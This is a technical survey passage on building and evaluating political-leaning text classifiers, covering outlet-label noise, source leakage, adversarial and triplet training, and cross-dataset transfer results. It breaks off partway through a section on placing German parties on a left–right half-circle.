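Even a perfect outlet rating is a good label for an article only if the article shares the outlet's leaning. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, using articles that people had labelled one by one. They also tested the assumptions that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics and that labellers' politics don't affect their labels. They warn that all three assumptions "could be invalid even for a small dataset".

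Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, report figures from what seems to be the same study. It compared the leanings of 460 articles on gun policy and immigration with those of their outlets, using the classes liberal, neutral and conservative. More than half of the articles had a different leaning from their outlet. The article labels were averages of ratings by five crowdworkers, which may have inflated the number of mismatches. If two raters find an article liberal and two find it conservative, the average is neutral, which counts as a mismatch for any partisan outlet.

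Baly and colleagues found a much lower figure. They downloaded 34,737 articles from AllSides, published by 73 outlets on 109 topics, and compared each article's label with its outlet's. The two labels differed for only 1,080 articles, or 3.11%. Volf and Simko cite this figure when they call the inaccuracy of outlet labels acceptable.

The noise in an ordinary news dataset is probably higher, because AllSides does not pick articles at random. For each major story, it shows coverage from the left, the center and the right. An editor who needs an article from the right about reopening after the coronavirus lockdown will probably choose one that argues for reopening over a neutral report from the same outlet. A dataset built by downloading everything an outlet publishes will include the neutral report.

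The article labels may not be independent of the outlet labels either. Baly and colleagues describe them as annotations of individual articles, but according to *HearHere*, AllSides classifies each article by its outlet. If that is correct, the two labels agree almost by definition. Some of the exceptions could be articles by columnists, since AllSides also rates individual writers. Baly and colleagues print an example in which one article from the right appears under the name of columnist Marc A. Thiessen instead of a newspaper.

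*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) introduced BASIL, a dataset for studying media bias that avoids both problems. It covers 100 news events from 2010 to 2019, with one article about each from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators read the three articles on each event side by side, without knowing their sources, and then discussed their disagreements. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (van den Berg and Markert, 2020) counted how many articles from each outlet the annotators had placed on the right, in the center and on the left.

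| Outlet | Right | Center | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| New York Times | 15 | 54 | 31 |
| Huffington Post | 10 | 52 | 38 |

More than half of the Huffington Post's articles were centrist, although it is the most liberal of the three outlets. If Fox News is labeled right, the Times center and the Huffington Post left, the outlet's label is wrong for 158 of the 300 articles, or 53%. If the Times is labeled left instead, the outlet's label is wrong for 60% of the articles.

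Most of the mismatches at the two partisan outlets are mild. Of the 112 mismatched articles from Fox News and the Huffington Post, 90 were centrist and 22 leaned the other way. Someone building a classifier could remove the centrist articles and train only on left and right, but 20% of the remaining articles (22 of 110) would still have the wrong label.

BASIL may overstate the noise in outlet labels. It contains only events that all three outlets covered, so it probably has more straight news and fewer opinion pieces than the outlets' full output. The annotators also read the articles side by side, and a mildly conservative article can seem centrist next to a strongly conservative one. When they ranked the three articles on each event, they put Fox News on the liberal side or the Huffington Post on the conservative side in only 17 of 100 cases. The outlets clearly differ on average, even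 though the outlet poorly predicts the leaning of a single article.

Park and colleagues got a result closer to the low figure from AllSides. They drew 1,000 articles from February 2018 and took the outlets' leanings from a BuzzFeed list. Two doctoral students in journalism then judged the articles without seeing the source. In the final comparison, 631 of 662 articles (95%) had the same leaning as their outlet. But the team had already removed 104 neutral articles from the 907 about American politics. If the neutral articles were spread evenly over the outlets, counting them as mismatches would raise the noise from 5% to about 15%.

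The choice of outlets also affects how well an outlet's label fits its articles. Many outlets in this sample exist to support one side, and their articles rarely lean the other way. All 79 articles from News Busters were conservative, and all 63 from the Palmer Report were liberal. But 5 of 12 articles from the Drudge Report, which BuzzFeed lists as right-leaning, were liberal, and 5 of 16 from the left-leaning Media Matters for America were conservative.

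| Study | Articles | Who judged the articles | Articles that differ from their outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues | 34,737 | AllSides | 3% |
| Park and colleagues | 662 | Journalism researchers | 5%, after removing neutral articles |
| Ganguly and colleagues | 460 | Crowdworkers | More than 50% |
| Fan and colleagues (BASIL) | 300 | Two annotators | 53% to 60% |

Neutral articles probably account for most of the difference in noise between the top and bottom of the table. The noise is low where researchers or editors leave them out and high where they stay in. Anyone scoring everything a newspaper prints should expect noise closer to that in the bottom half, unless the newspaper is openly partisan. Outlet labels are still much better for leaning than for credibility, where Park and colleagues found that the ratings of the outlet and the article agreed only 51% of the time.

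### A competition with both kinds of label

A 2019 competition let researchers test how much outlet labels help in training. In *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019) asked teams to build systems that recognize hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that take an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint. The systems only had to classify each article as hyperpartisan or not, without identifying which side it was on.

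The organizers provided two datasets. The larger one had 754,000 articles, each labelled according to its publisher. The labels came from lists by BuzzFeed and Media Bias/Fact Check, which disagreed on only nine of several hundred publishers, so errors in the publisher ratings were probably not the main problem with these labels. The smaller dataset had 1,273 articles, each rated by three people. The raters' agreement was only 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

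For the main ranking, the organizers tested the systems on 628 of the hand-labelled articles, half of them hyperpartisan. None came from a publisher in the hand-labelled training data. The best of the 42 teams trained on the other 645 hand-labelled articles and reached an accuracy of 0.822. It found no way to benefit from the hundreds of thousands of publisher-labelled articles. The runner-up, at 0.820, also trained only on the hand labels. The third-place team, at 0.809, used the publisher-labelled articles only to find telling phrases. Kiesel and colleagues list five teams as training only on publisher labels, with accuracies from 0.578 to 0.729.

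Part of this advantage was to be expected, since the test used the same kind of hand label as the small training set. But publisher labels also worked poorly when the test articles were labelled by publisher. On 4,000 such articles, all from new publishers, the best system scored only 0.706, and it came 27th on the hand-labelled articles. The system that won on the hand-labelled articles came eighth on the publisher-labelled ones, with 0.643.

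Kiesel and colleagues suspect that the publisher labels are wrong for the most informative articles. A model could learn to separate hyperpartisan language from a hyperpartisan website's usual style by training on the website's sober reports, but those reports are labelled hyperpartisan. Three teams tried to fix this by training a model on the hand-labelled articles, running it on the large dataset and removing the articles where it disagreed with the publisher's label. Their final scores of 0.742, 0.758 and 0.791 were respectable but below the leaders'. Another team used the large dataset to teach its model the vocabulary of news before training on hand labels, and reported a gain in accuracy.

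These systems used early language models or simple word counts, and a current model might learn more from the large dataset. But the problem with the labels remains, because a stronger model is also better at recognizing a publisher's style.

### What label noise does to a test score

Noise in the labels affects testing as well as training. Suppose a test set has 100 articles, each labeled left or right according to its outlet, and 20 of the labels are wrong, as in BASIL without the centrist articles. Suppose also that a classifier correctly identifies the true leaning of 90% of the articles, and that its errors are independent of the errors in the labels.

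On the 80 articles with correct labels, the classifier agrees with the label 72 times. On the 20 articles with wrong labels, it is right 18 times, and the test counts all 18 as mistakes. It is wrong twice, and the test counts both as successes. Its score is therefore 74%, although its true accuracy is 90%. In general, a classifier with true accuracy $a$, tested on labels with noise $\varepsilon$, gets the score

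$$s = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

which here is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$.

A classifier that uses no political content but always identifies the outlet, perhaps by its house style, would reproduce the outlet's label for all 100 articles. It would score 100% against those labels, although its true accuracy is 80%. Choosing the classifier with the higher score would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

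Even a perfect reader would score 80% on this test. A classifier can score much higher only by repeating the labels' mistakes. With noise of 3.11%, the good reader would score 87.5% and the outlet recognizer would be right 97% of the time. A builder who trusts the AllSides figure therefore has little reason to worry about outlet recognition, unless the classifier will be used on outlets that weren't in its training data.

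Training also pushes a model toward recognizing outlets, because doing so lowers the loss. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that judges every text's leaning correctly can do no better than give the correct side a probability of 0.8, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.50. A model that recognizes every outlet can give the recorded label a probability close to 1, for a loss close to 0. Random labeling errors would not push the model toward recognizing outlets, because no feature of the text would predict them.

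The 74% figure depends on both assumptions. If the classifier's ten errors all fall on articles with wrong labels, its score rises to 90%. If they all fall on articles with correct labels, it drops to 70%. Some overlap is likely, since a classifier trained on outlet labels will tend to repeat their mistakes. With three classes, the classifier and the label may both be wrong but disagree, so the score would be between 72% and 74% if their errors were still independent.

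Baly and colleagues accept outlet labels for training but object to using them for testing. They criticize an earlier study by Kulkarni and colleagues for testing on outlet labels, with articles from the same outlets in the training and test sets. That study's models also took the web address of each article as input, and the address usually contains the outlet's name. Baly and colleagues instead tested on outlets absent from training, and used adversarial training to discourage the model from relying on features that identify the outlet.

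A few hundred hand-labelled articles are enough for a rough check. They can be used to estimate how often the outlet's label is wrong for an article, and how often the classifier is right in those cases. A classifier that has learned to judge the political leaning of the text well will get most of those articles right, while one that has only learned to recognize the outlet will get them all wrong.

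### Links, hashtags, communities and follows

Posts on social media have no publisher with a rating, so researchers infer labels from what users do. The most direct method labels a post by the news articles it links to. If a tweet links to an article on a right-leaning site, the tweet gets the label "right". This method assumes that people share articles they agree with, and any error in the outlet's rating carries over to the label. It also leaves out every post without a link.

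Kamal, Little and colleagues tested this rule in *Modeling Political Orientation of Social Media Posts* (2023). They collected AllSides ratings for 422 news sites and reduced them to left (−1), center (0) and right (+1). For a post with several links, they averaged these values and labelled the post right if the average was above about 0.1, left if it was below about −0.1, and center otherwise. They applied the rule to 289,738 tweets from 2018 and about 1.4 million posts from Gab, a platform whose users mostly support the far right. A political scientist then labelled 161 of the tweets by hand, and the rule's labels matched on 151 of them (94%).

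The test was easier than it sounds, because the expert started from the outlet's rating and decided only whether the tweet agreed with the outlet. If it did, it received the outlet's leaning, and otherwise it received the opposite one. Tweets that linked to a centrist outlet stayed in the center either way, so all 41 of them matched automatically. The rule was right for 110 of the other 120 tweets, or 92%. This shows that people on Twitter usually share partisan news approvingly, but not that a careful reader would find the same leaning in the tweet itself, which might only repeat a neutral headline.

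Kamal and colleagues also tried to identify tweets that attack the article they link to. They measured the sentiment of each tweet with three standard tools and swapped the left and right labels whenever the result was negative. Agreement with the expert fell to 83 of 161 tweets. Excluding centrist tweets, it was 42 of 120 (35%), which is worse than chance.

The likely reason is that political news is mostly negative. In BASIL, 82% of the passages that Fan and colleagues marked as biased were unfavorable to their target. Someone who shares an article attacking a senator and adds "what a disgrace" agrees with the article, but the sentiment rule treats the comment as disagreement. The same rule labelled more than half of the posts on Gab, a far-right platform, as left or center, which is implausible.

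The simple link rule may work less well on Gab than on Twitter. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* reports that Gab users linked to news sites of every leaning, and some may have posted liberal articles to mock them. Kamal and colleagues had no hand labels for Gab, so the share of wrong link labels is unknown. Their classifier matched the link labels on 99% of the Gab posts, compared with 76% of the tweets. If 8% of the labels were wrong, a classifier that labeled every post correctly would match only about 92% of them. The 99% match may come from reposts, since the original Gab collection includes them and a random split can put copies of one post into both the training and the test data.

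Labelling text by hashtag assumes that people who use a slogan support it, but opponents also use slogans to mock them or to reach the other side's audience. "Another #MAGA rally, another hour of lies" would get the label "right-wing". The hashtag is also part of the text, so a classifier can learn to predict the label from that one word and ignore the rest. To prevent this, the builder has to delete the labelling hashtags before training. Even then, the training data will include only people who write in slogans.

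Labeling posts by community relies on the assumption that people post where others share their politics. Every post in a forum for conservatives, for example, is labeled conservative. This produces a lot of data quickly, but visitors also post there to argue, and regular members joke and discuss moderation and the weather. Communities also develop their own jargon, which a classifier can recognize as easily as a newspaper's house style.

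Labeling users by the accounts they follow assumes that people mostly follow politicians and media they agree with. But journalists and researchers follow all sides, and some people follow a president because of the office. The label describes the account, so it is applied to all of the user's posts, including nonpolitical ones. Labeling parliamentary speeches by the speaker's party works the same way, except that the party is on record and the user's politics are a guess. A filter for political content can remove the nonpolitical posts, but a conservative user's post in favor of a higher minimum wage will stay labeled "right" unless someone reads it.

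## Training the classifier to read leaning rather than source

Party, outlet and account labels describe the source rather than the text, so a classifier trained on them may give scores to texts that have no leaning, or it may recognize the source and infer the label from that (source leakage). Builders deal with the first problem by filtering. Source leakage is much harder to prevent, and it can stay hidden until someone uses the classifier on new texts.

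### Removing texts that are not about politics

Without a politicalness filter, non-political articles pull a newspaper's average score toward the center. Suppose a newspaper's political articles average 0.40 but make up only 60% of its output, and the rest, such as recipes and match reports, averages 0. The newspaper's overall score is then 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. A second newspaper with the same politics but only 40% political articles would score 0.16. Schneider and colleagues filter their newspaper articles to avoid this effect.

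They took the labels for their filter from the newspapers' own sections. Texts from all the political sections formed one class and texts from the other sections, such as entertainment, formed the second, which gave a balanced set of 234,978 texts. They then fine-tuned a German version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, to tell the two classes apart. Only texts with a probability of at least 0.8 of being political go on to the leaning classifier. The sentence about family policy passed with a probability of 0.99.

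The filter reached an F1 of 0.99 on its test set, but the test labels came from newspaper sections, which are only a proxy for whether an article is political. A report on cuts to museum funding counts as nonpolitical if it appeared in the culture pages, so the filter is scored as correct when it rejects the report. Schneider and colleagues expect the filter to do slightly worse on other kinds of text.

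For English, Volf and Simko compared three existing filters on a mixture of party platforms, news, recipes, film reviews, Reddit comments and other texts, about half of them political. They took up to 1,000 texts from each dataset. Political DEBATE, a model by Burnham and colleagues, did best with an F1 of 90.4 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 75.1. Political DEBATE predicts whether a text supports a given sentence, in this case "This text is about politics" or its opposite, so it needs no further training for this task.

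The filter rejects political texts more often than it accepts nonpolitical ones. Random losses have little effect on a newspaper's average, but if the filter mostly rejected columns about family life, for example, it might remove some of the most revealing articles. Changing the threshold would hardly help, because the filter's confidence is above 0.99 for 90% of texts.

Volf and Simko also trained their own filters on all but one of 28 datasets and tested them on the one left out. The filters scored between 96 and 98 on familiar datasets and only four or five points lower on the new one. The small drop is encouraging, but most of the datasets are entirely political or entirely nonpolitical, so a filter can score well by recognizing a recipe or a product review. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the filters would sort the borderline articles in a newspaper.

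### The same test articles with and without their outlets

Baly and colleagues measured the effect of source leakage by changing the training data while keeping the test articles the same.

The researchers set aside 1,200 articles from AllSides as the test set, 100 from each of 12 outlets. In the first version, they used the other 5,470 articles from these outlets for training and for validation, which is the step where settings are chosen. In the second version, they left those articles out, so the classifier had never seen anything from the 12 outlets before the test. In both versions, they removed the names of the authors and the outlet from the text.

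The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two kinds of network at classifying text as left, center or right. One is an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, and the other is BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

| Model | Test outlets present in training | Test outlets absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2 | 32.3 |
| BERT | 79.8 | 36.8 |
| Always guessing the largest class | 41.7 | 41.7 |

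BERT's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, to near the 33% expected from random guessing. The second version had a smaller training set, with 22,969 articles instead of 26,828, but that can hardly account for the drop.

Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to identify an article's outlet. It chose correctly among 73 outlets 80.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for always choosing the most common one. A model this accurate could score 80% on leaning just by recognizing outlets. It would identify the right outlet for about 80% of the articles, and the outlet's label is right for 97% of those, which gives 78%. Correct guesses on the other articles would add a few points. The two tests used different articles, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that source leakage could account for BERT's entire score.

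The size of the drop depends on which outlets are used. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) used a slightly larger version of the dataset, with 389 outlets, and drew the test outlets at random. A classifier built on BERT labeled 74.9% of articles correctly after an ordinary random split and 51.6% when the test outlets were new. This drop of 23.3 percentage points is about half the one Baly and colleagues found.

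### Training against an outlet classifier

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adversarial training, adds a second classifier trained to predict which outlet published the article. The encoder, a part of the network that both classifiers share, turns the article into a vector that they take as input.

Training then has conflicting goals. The leaning classifier learns to predict the leaning from the vector, and the outlet classifier learns to predict the outlet. The encoder changes in whatever way helps the first and hinders the second. For article $i$, let $L_y^i$ be the loss of the leaning classifier and $L_m^i$ the loss of the outlet classifier. The encoder's weights $\theta_f$ and the leaning classifier's weights $\theta_y$ change so as to reduce

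$$\sum_i L_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda \sum_i L_m^i(\theta_f,\theta_m)$$

while the outlet classifier's own weights $\theta_m$ change so as to reduce $L_m$. The minus sign means that the encoder benefits when the outlet classifier fails. In practice, a component called a gradient reversal layer flips the outlet classifier's correction before it reaches the encoder.

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7. Suppose the encoder learned to register a newspaper's habit of writing "Mr." before surnames, and this lowered the leaning loss by 0.10 and the outlet loss by 0.20. The total loss would rise by 0.04 (−0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20), so training would discourage it. If registering some other phrase lowered the leaning loss by the same amount but the outlet loss by only 0.05, the total loss would fall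 by 0.065, and training would favor it.

On articles from new outlets, this raised BERT's accuracy from 36.8% to 46.2% and the LSTM's from 32.3% to 40.6%. BERT recovered about a fifth of the accuracy it had lost. The method can't remove all traces of the outlet without also removing information about leaning, because leaning itself helps to identify the outlet. For example, someone who knows that an article leans right can rule out most left-leaning newspapers.

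### Triplets across and within outlets

The second remedy takes place before the ordinary training and uses three articles at a time. The anchor is any article. The positive example has the same leaning as the anchor but comes from a different outlet, and the negative example has a different leaning but comes from the same outlet. If $a$, $p$ and $n$ are their vectors and $D$ is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

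$$L = \max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \epsilon,\ 0\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a margin that the builder chooses. An encoder that registers mainly house style will place the two articles from the same outlet close together. If their distance is 0.6, the distance to the positive example is 1.5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 1.9. Training moves the vectors until the articles with the same leaning are closer together by at least the margin. With distances of 0.4 to the positive example and 1.6 to the negative one, the loss is 0.

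Baly and colleagues drew 35,017 such triplets, each with three articles on the same topic so that the encoder couldn't separate them by subject. They then trained the network on the leaning labels as usual. BERT's accuracy on the new outlets rose to 51.4%, recovering about a third of the loss, and the LSTM's rose to 46.4%. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

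The triplets rely on a small set of articles. Each triplet needs two articles from one outlet with different leanings, so at least one of them must differ from the outlet's own rating. The dataset has only 1,080 such articles, so each must appear in more than 30 triplets on average. If many are by guest columnists, the encoder may learn to recognize those columnists. A builder whose labels all come from outlet ratings can't use this remedy, because every article from an outlet will have the same label.

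Even with the better remedy, BERT's accuracy was less than ten points above that of always guessing the largest class. Baly and colleagues improved accuracy further by adding information about the outlet. They averaged the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 of each outlet's Twitter followers into one vector. A classifier given only this vector was right 62.7% of the time. Adding the article's text raised accuracy to 63.1% without a remedy and to 72.0% with triplet training.

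These are the best results in the study, but they rely on information about an outlet's followers. That information is the same for every article from the outlet, so it pulls all those articles toward one score. This may help in rating an unfamiliar website, but it makes it harder to tell whether one article in a conservative newspaper leans left.

### Comparing reports of the same story

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the triplet method in *POLITICS*. They objected that articles on the same topic can still be about quite different things. For example, a report on Japan's economy and one on Indian troops might both come under "Asia". Their model, also called POLITICS, instead compares reports of the same event.

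The researchers collected 3.7 million articles on American politics from 11 outlets and grouped them by story. A program matched articles from different outlets by comparing their wording and the people, places and organizations they mention. Matched articles also had to appear within three days of each other. This produced about 1.06 million groups, averaging 4.3 articles each.

Starting from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, they continued the pretraining with three tasks:

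- In the first kind of triplet, all three articles cover the same story. The anchor and the positive example come from outlets on the same side, and the negative example comes from the other side.
- The second kind keeps the anchor and the positive example, but the negative example is an article from the anchor's own outlet about another story. An encoder that relies on house style will place these two articles close together and incur a loss.
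- The model also has to fill in missing words, with names and emotional words missing more often than others.

The two triplet losses each have a weight of 0.25, and the missing-word loss has a weight of 0.5. The method works with outlet labels alone because the second kind of triplet doesn't need articles of different leanings from the same outlet.

After fine-tuning, POLITICS averaged a macro-F1 of 68.6 on six tests of leaning, compared with 64.3 for RoBERTa. Most of the gain came from the first kind of triplet, without which the score fell by 6.9 points. Leaving out the second kind, which was meant to discourage source leakage, barely changed the leaning score (+0.2) but lowered scores on stance. Liu and colleagues also pretrained a model on their own news collection using Baly and colleagues' method of building triplets, and it scored nearly as well on leaning (68.1).

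These tests may have been unable to show the benefit of discouraging leakage. In the AllSides test, for example, Liu and colleagues trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, so the same outlets could appear in both, and a model that recognized an outlet would have an advantage. Liu and colleagues also note that they always trained and tested on the same kind of text and still needed to evaluate performance across different kinds.

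### Trained on one dataset, tested on the others

Volf and Simko provided much of that evaluation. Their datasets contain news, tweets by American politicians, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements generated by GPT-4. They fine-tuned each of four language models on up to 2,000 texts from a single dataset, then tested it on other texts from that dataset and on all the remaining datasets.

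For the datasets with a center class, POLITICS averaged an F1 of 81.1 on the familiar dataset and 46.4 on the others. BERT's score fell from 71.3 to 37.9, and RoBERTa's from 74.6 to 36.1. A random choice among three equally common classes would score about 33, so BERT and RoBERTa had learned almost nothing that carried over to the other datasets. The advantage POLITICS had is partly unfair, because one of the datasets is a sample of the news collection Liu and colleagues had used to pretrain it, and others probably include the same outlets.

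Models published by other people followed the same pattern. One trained on short statements written by GPT-4 scored 82 on those statements but only 16 to 18 on five news datasets. A model that gave every text the same label would score about 17.

Volf and Simko then dropped two datasets that shared many articles with each other and with the AllSides dataset of Baly and colleagues. They trained on all the remaining datasets except one and tested on the one left out. With up to 10,000 texts from each dataset, POLITICS averaged 84.9 on familiar data and 64.1 on the left-out dataset. DeBERTa-large, a bigger model, averaged 75.4 and 66.2. The table gives the F1 on each dataset when it was left out.

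| Left-out dataset | Classes | POLITICS | DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides articles (Baly and colleagues) | 3 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| News from 11 outlets (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | 60.6 | 52.0 |
| News from a web crawl | 3 | 58.0 | 45.9 |
| Short news texts (Qbias) | 3 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 statements, first set | 3 | 45.9 | 46.0 |
| Party platforms | 2 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 statements, second set | 2 | 86.5 | 96.2 |
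| News from left and right outlets | 2 | 72.7 | 77.9 |
| Podcast descriptions | 2 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| Politicians' tweets | 2 | 62.0 | 71.3 |

DeBERTa-large has the higher overall average because it leads by about eight points on the datasets without a center class. On the five datasets with a center class, which include most of the news datasets, POLITICS averages 54 and DeBERTa-large 50. DeBERTa-large's higher overall average is therefore not a good reason to choose it for scoring ordinary newspapers.

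The results on left-out datasets are probably still too high. Volf and Simko used labeled texts from the left-out dataset to decide when to stop training, and nobody has such labels for a new collection. Several of the news datasets also use AllSides ratings and probably cover many of the same outlets, so leaving out one dataset may not remove an outlet such as Fox News from the training data.

Volf and Simko trained their final models on all ten datasets and tested them on other texts from the same datasets. DeBERTa-large reached an average F1 of 87.2. Its F1 on a new kind of text is likely to be closer to 66, or 50 if the texts include centrist ones. The researchers warn that they haven't checked whether the models learned the characteristics of particular outlets.

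### From politicians to ordinary users

Social media researchers had run into the same problem much earlier. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) noticed that studies reporting over 90% accuracy had tested mostly on politicians and people who stated their party in their profile. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each user in three groups of Americans.

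The first group was 397 governors, senators and representatives. The second was 1,837 people who declared a political side in their profile. The third group, which Cohen and Ruths called politically modest, was meant to represent typical users who sometimes discuss politics. Its 262 members did not declare a side, but they wrote enough about politics for human readers to tell which side they were on.

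Standard classifiers that could identify the party of over 90% of politicians were right for only about 65% of the modest users, even when trained on such users. Since 157 of the 262 modest users were Democrats, always guessing "Democrat" would have been right for 60%. Most Twitter users would be even harder to classify, because the researchers had to leave out everyone whose tweets gave no clear sign of their leaning.

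A classifier trained on politicians did far worse. It was right for 91% of other politicians but only 11% of the modest users. Always answering "Republican" would have been right for 40% of the modest users, so the words that marked a politician's party must mostly have indicated the opposite party among these users. One possible reason is that politicians promote their own side's slogans, while ordinary users often mention the other side's to complain about them.

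### From Congress to websites

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das compared three sources with obvious labels. The first was speeches in Congress, labeled by party. The second was articles from the left-leaning website Salon and the right-leaning website Townhall. The third was political articles from the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia.

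The table gives the AUC for a classifier based on word pairs, with training and test texts always from the same year. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random conservative text as more conservative than a random liberal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
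| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

All three classifiers score well on the kind of text they were trained on, but nearly all of their results on other kinds are close to chance. The best transfer, from Congress to the news websites, scored 0.67, and a method designed to adapt classifiers to new kinds of text raised this only to 0.69. Yan and colleagues found that phrases move quickly from politicians into the media, which gives some support to the way Gentzkow and Shapiro measured newspaper slant.

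The researchers then used the three classifiers to rank the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators from most liberal to most conservative, based on their writing. The rankings were almost uncorrelated (between −0.07 and 0.01). The administrator ranked most liberal by the Congress classifier was 282nd in the news classifier's ranking and 487th in the wiki classifier's. Without labels for the administrators, nobody could tell which ranking to believe, if any.

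Yan and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers had missed a common idea of left and right or the labels did not share one. They trained classifiers on Salon and Townhall articles and added speeches from Congress. The speeches never improved the results, and made them worse once the training data included at least 10% of the news articles. They concluded that the difference between Salon and Townhall is not the same as that between Democrats and Republicans in Congress.

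Volf and Simko mixed many datasets to improve transfer, which seems to contradict this result, but they were preparing for texts without any labels. Yan and colleagues tested what happens when a builder already has labeled texts of the right kind. Adding other kinds of text may make a classifier worse in that case, even if it helps when no such labeled texts are available.

### New issues, later years and other countries

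Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, tried to improve transfer by teaching a model more about the texts. They continued training RoBERTa on Liu and colleagues' news collection, using a triplet objective and the prediction of missing words. Some versions were also trained to predict each article's themes, its overall tone (how positive or negative it was), or both, using labels from GDELT, a database of world news.

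The extra tasks brought no general improvement, as each helped with some topics or kinds of error and made others worse. On a version of the AllSides dataset whose test outlets appeared in neither pretraining nor fine-tuning, every model had a macro-F1 between about 34 and 39. Volf and Simko's models scored over 60 on AllSides articles when trained without the AllSides dataset. The two studies differ in their models, test articles and amount of training data, but one likely reason for the gap is that Volf and Simko's other datasets still included articles from many of the test outlets.

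Chatterjee and Bauer also counted reversals, where the model places a left-wing text on the right or vice versa. On the AllSides articles, the triplets and missing words reduced reversals from 43% to 21% of the left and right articles, while macro-F1 rose by only about one point. The model classified slightly fewer of these left and right articles correctly, because it labeled more of them centrist. For a score between −1 and +1 this is still an improvement, since mistaking left for center is a smaller error than mistaking left for right. However, the additional centrist labels also make partisan outlets look more moderate than they are.

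Their results on tweets depended heavily on which issues were in the training data. The tweets were labeled left, center or right and covered twelve political issues, including military force and diplomatic strategy. When the training data covered all the issues, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 50.7 and put 33% of the left and right tweets on the opposite side. On issues missing from training, its macro-F1 fell to 27.5 and it put most of the left and right tweets (62%) on the opposite side. The versions with triplets, themes and tone did about as badly.

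New issues also arise over time. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006. Its AUC was 0.87 on articles from 2007 and declined substantially on articles from later years, up to 2014, although they came from the same websites. Schneider and colleagues recommend retraining at regular intervals or whenever politics has visibly shifted. Retraining keeps the classifier up to date but changes the scale. If a party's average moves from 0.3 to 0.2 after retraining, the party may have moved or the classifier may have changed. Scoring the same older texts with both versions would show how much of the difference comes from the classifier.

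None of these studies moved a classifier from one country to another, so they don't show how much worse it would perform, but there are good reasons to expect some loss. Schneider and colleagues note that Germans and Americans disagree fundamentally about public health care and labor rights. A statement in favor of public health insurance is good evidence of left leaning in the United States, but Christian Democrats in Germany may make it too. Translating the texts would not change this. Chatterjee and Bauer likewise warn against applying results from mostly American data to other countries or periods without a new evaluation.

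### How to split the data

The builder should assign whole sources to training, validation or testing, so that no news outlet, and no author of speeches or posts, appears in more than one part. The rule also applies to any political pretraining the model has had. If the test set includes an outlet from POLITICS's pretraining data, for example, the test doesn't fully measure performance on new outlets.

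Copied text also needs care, because newspapers reprint agency reports, datasets overlap, and one speech may exist in several rewritten versions. Volf and Simko searched for shared articles by taking 50 characters from the middle of each text in one dataset and looking for them in another. This sometimes produces false matches, because two articles may quote the same politician, but it is fast enough for very large collections.

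The labels in the test set should play no part in choosing the model. Baly and colleagues used 15 outlets for validation and 12 others for the final test, none of which the model had trained on. If the data include several kinds of text, the builder can leave two kinds out of training and use one to choose the model and the other to test it.

The test should also resemble the intended use. A classifier meant to score next year's newspapers should be tested on articles later than any in its training data, and one meant to score ordinary users should be tested on ordinary users. Schneider and colleagues train on speeches and party answers and then test on newspapers, so their leaning classifier can't do better on the test by recognizing a newspaper from its training data.

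An ordinary random split is still worth running, and both results should be reported, ideally on the same test articles. A large gap between them suggests that the classifier relies on recognizing sources. For both results, the builder should also report the accuracy of always guessing the largest class and the share of left and right texts classified as the opposite leaning.

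## Turning party probabilities into one left–right number

The party classifier of Schneider and colleagues returns six probabilities for each text, one per party. To get a single number for comparing newspapers, Schneider and colleagues assign each party a direction on a half-circle and add up the directions, giving more weight to parties that are more likely to approve of the text.

### Placing six parties on a half-circle

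The half-circle runs from −90° on the left through 0° at the top to 90° on the right. A party vector is an arrow of length one that points from the center of the circle to the party's place on the arc. Schneider and colleagues chose to fix Die Linke at −90°, the FDP at 0° and the AfD at 90°. They also decided, from general knowledge of German politics, that the Greens and the SPD belong between Die Linke and the FDP, and the CDU/CSU between the FDP and the AfD.

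The exact angles of the Greens, the SPD and the CDU/CSU come from the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers. For each statement, two parties have a distance of 0 if they gave the same answer, 0.5 if one was neutral and the other took a side, and 1 if one approved and the other rejected. Their overall distance is the average over all the statements that both answered. With $I$ identical, $P$ partly different and $O$ opposite answers, it is

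$$d = \frac{0.5\,P + O}{I + P + O}$$

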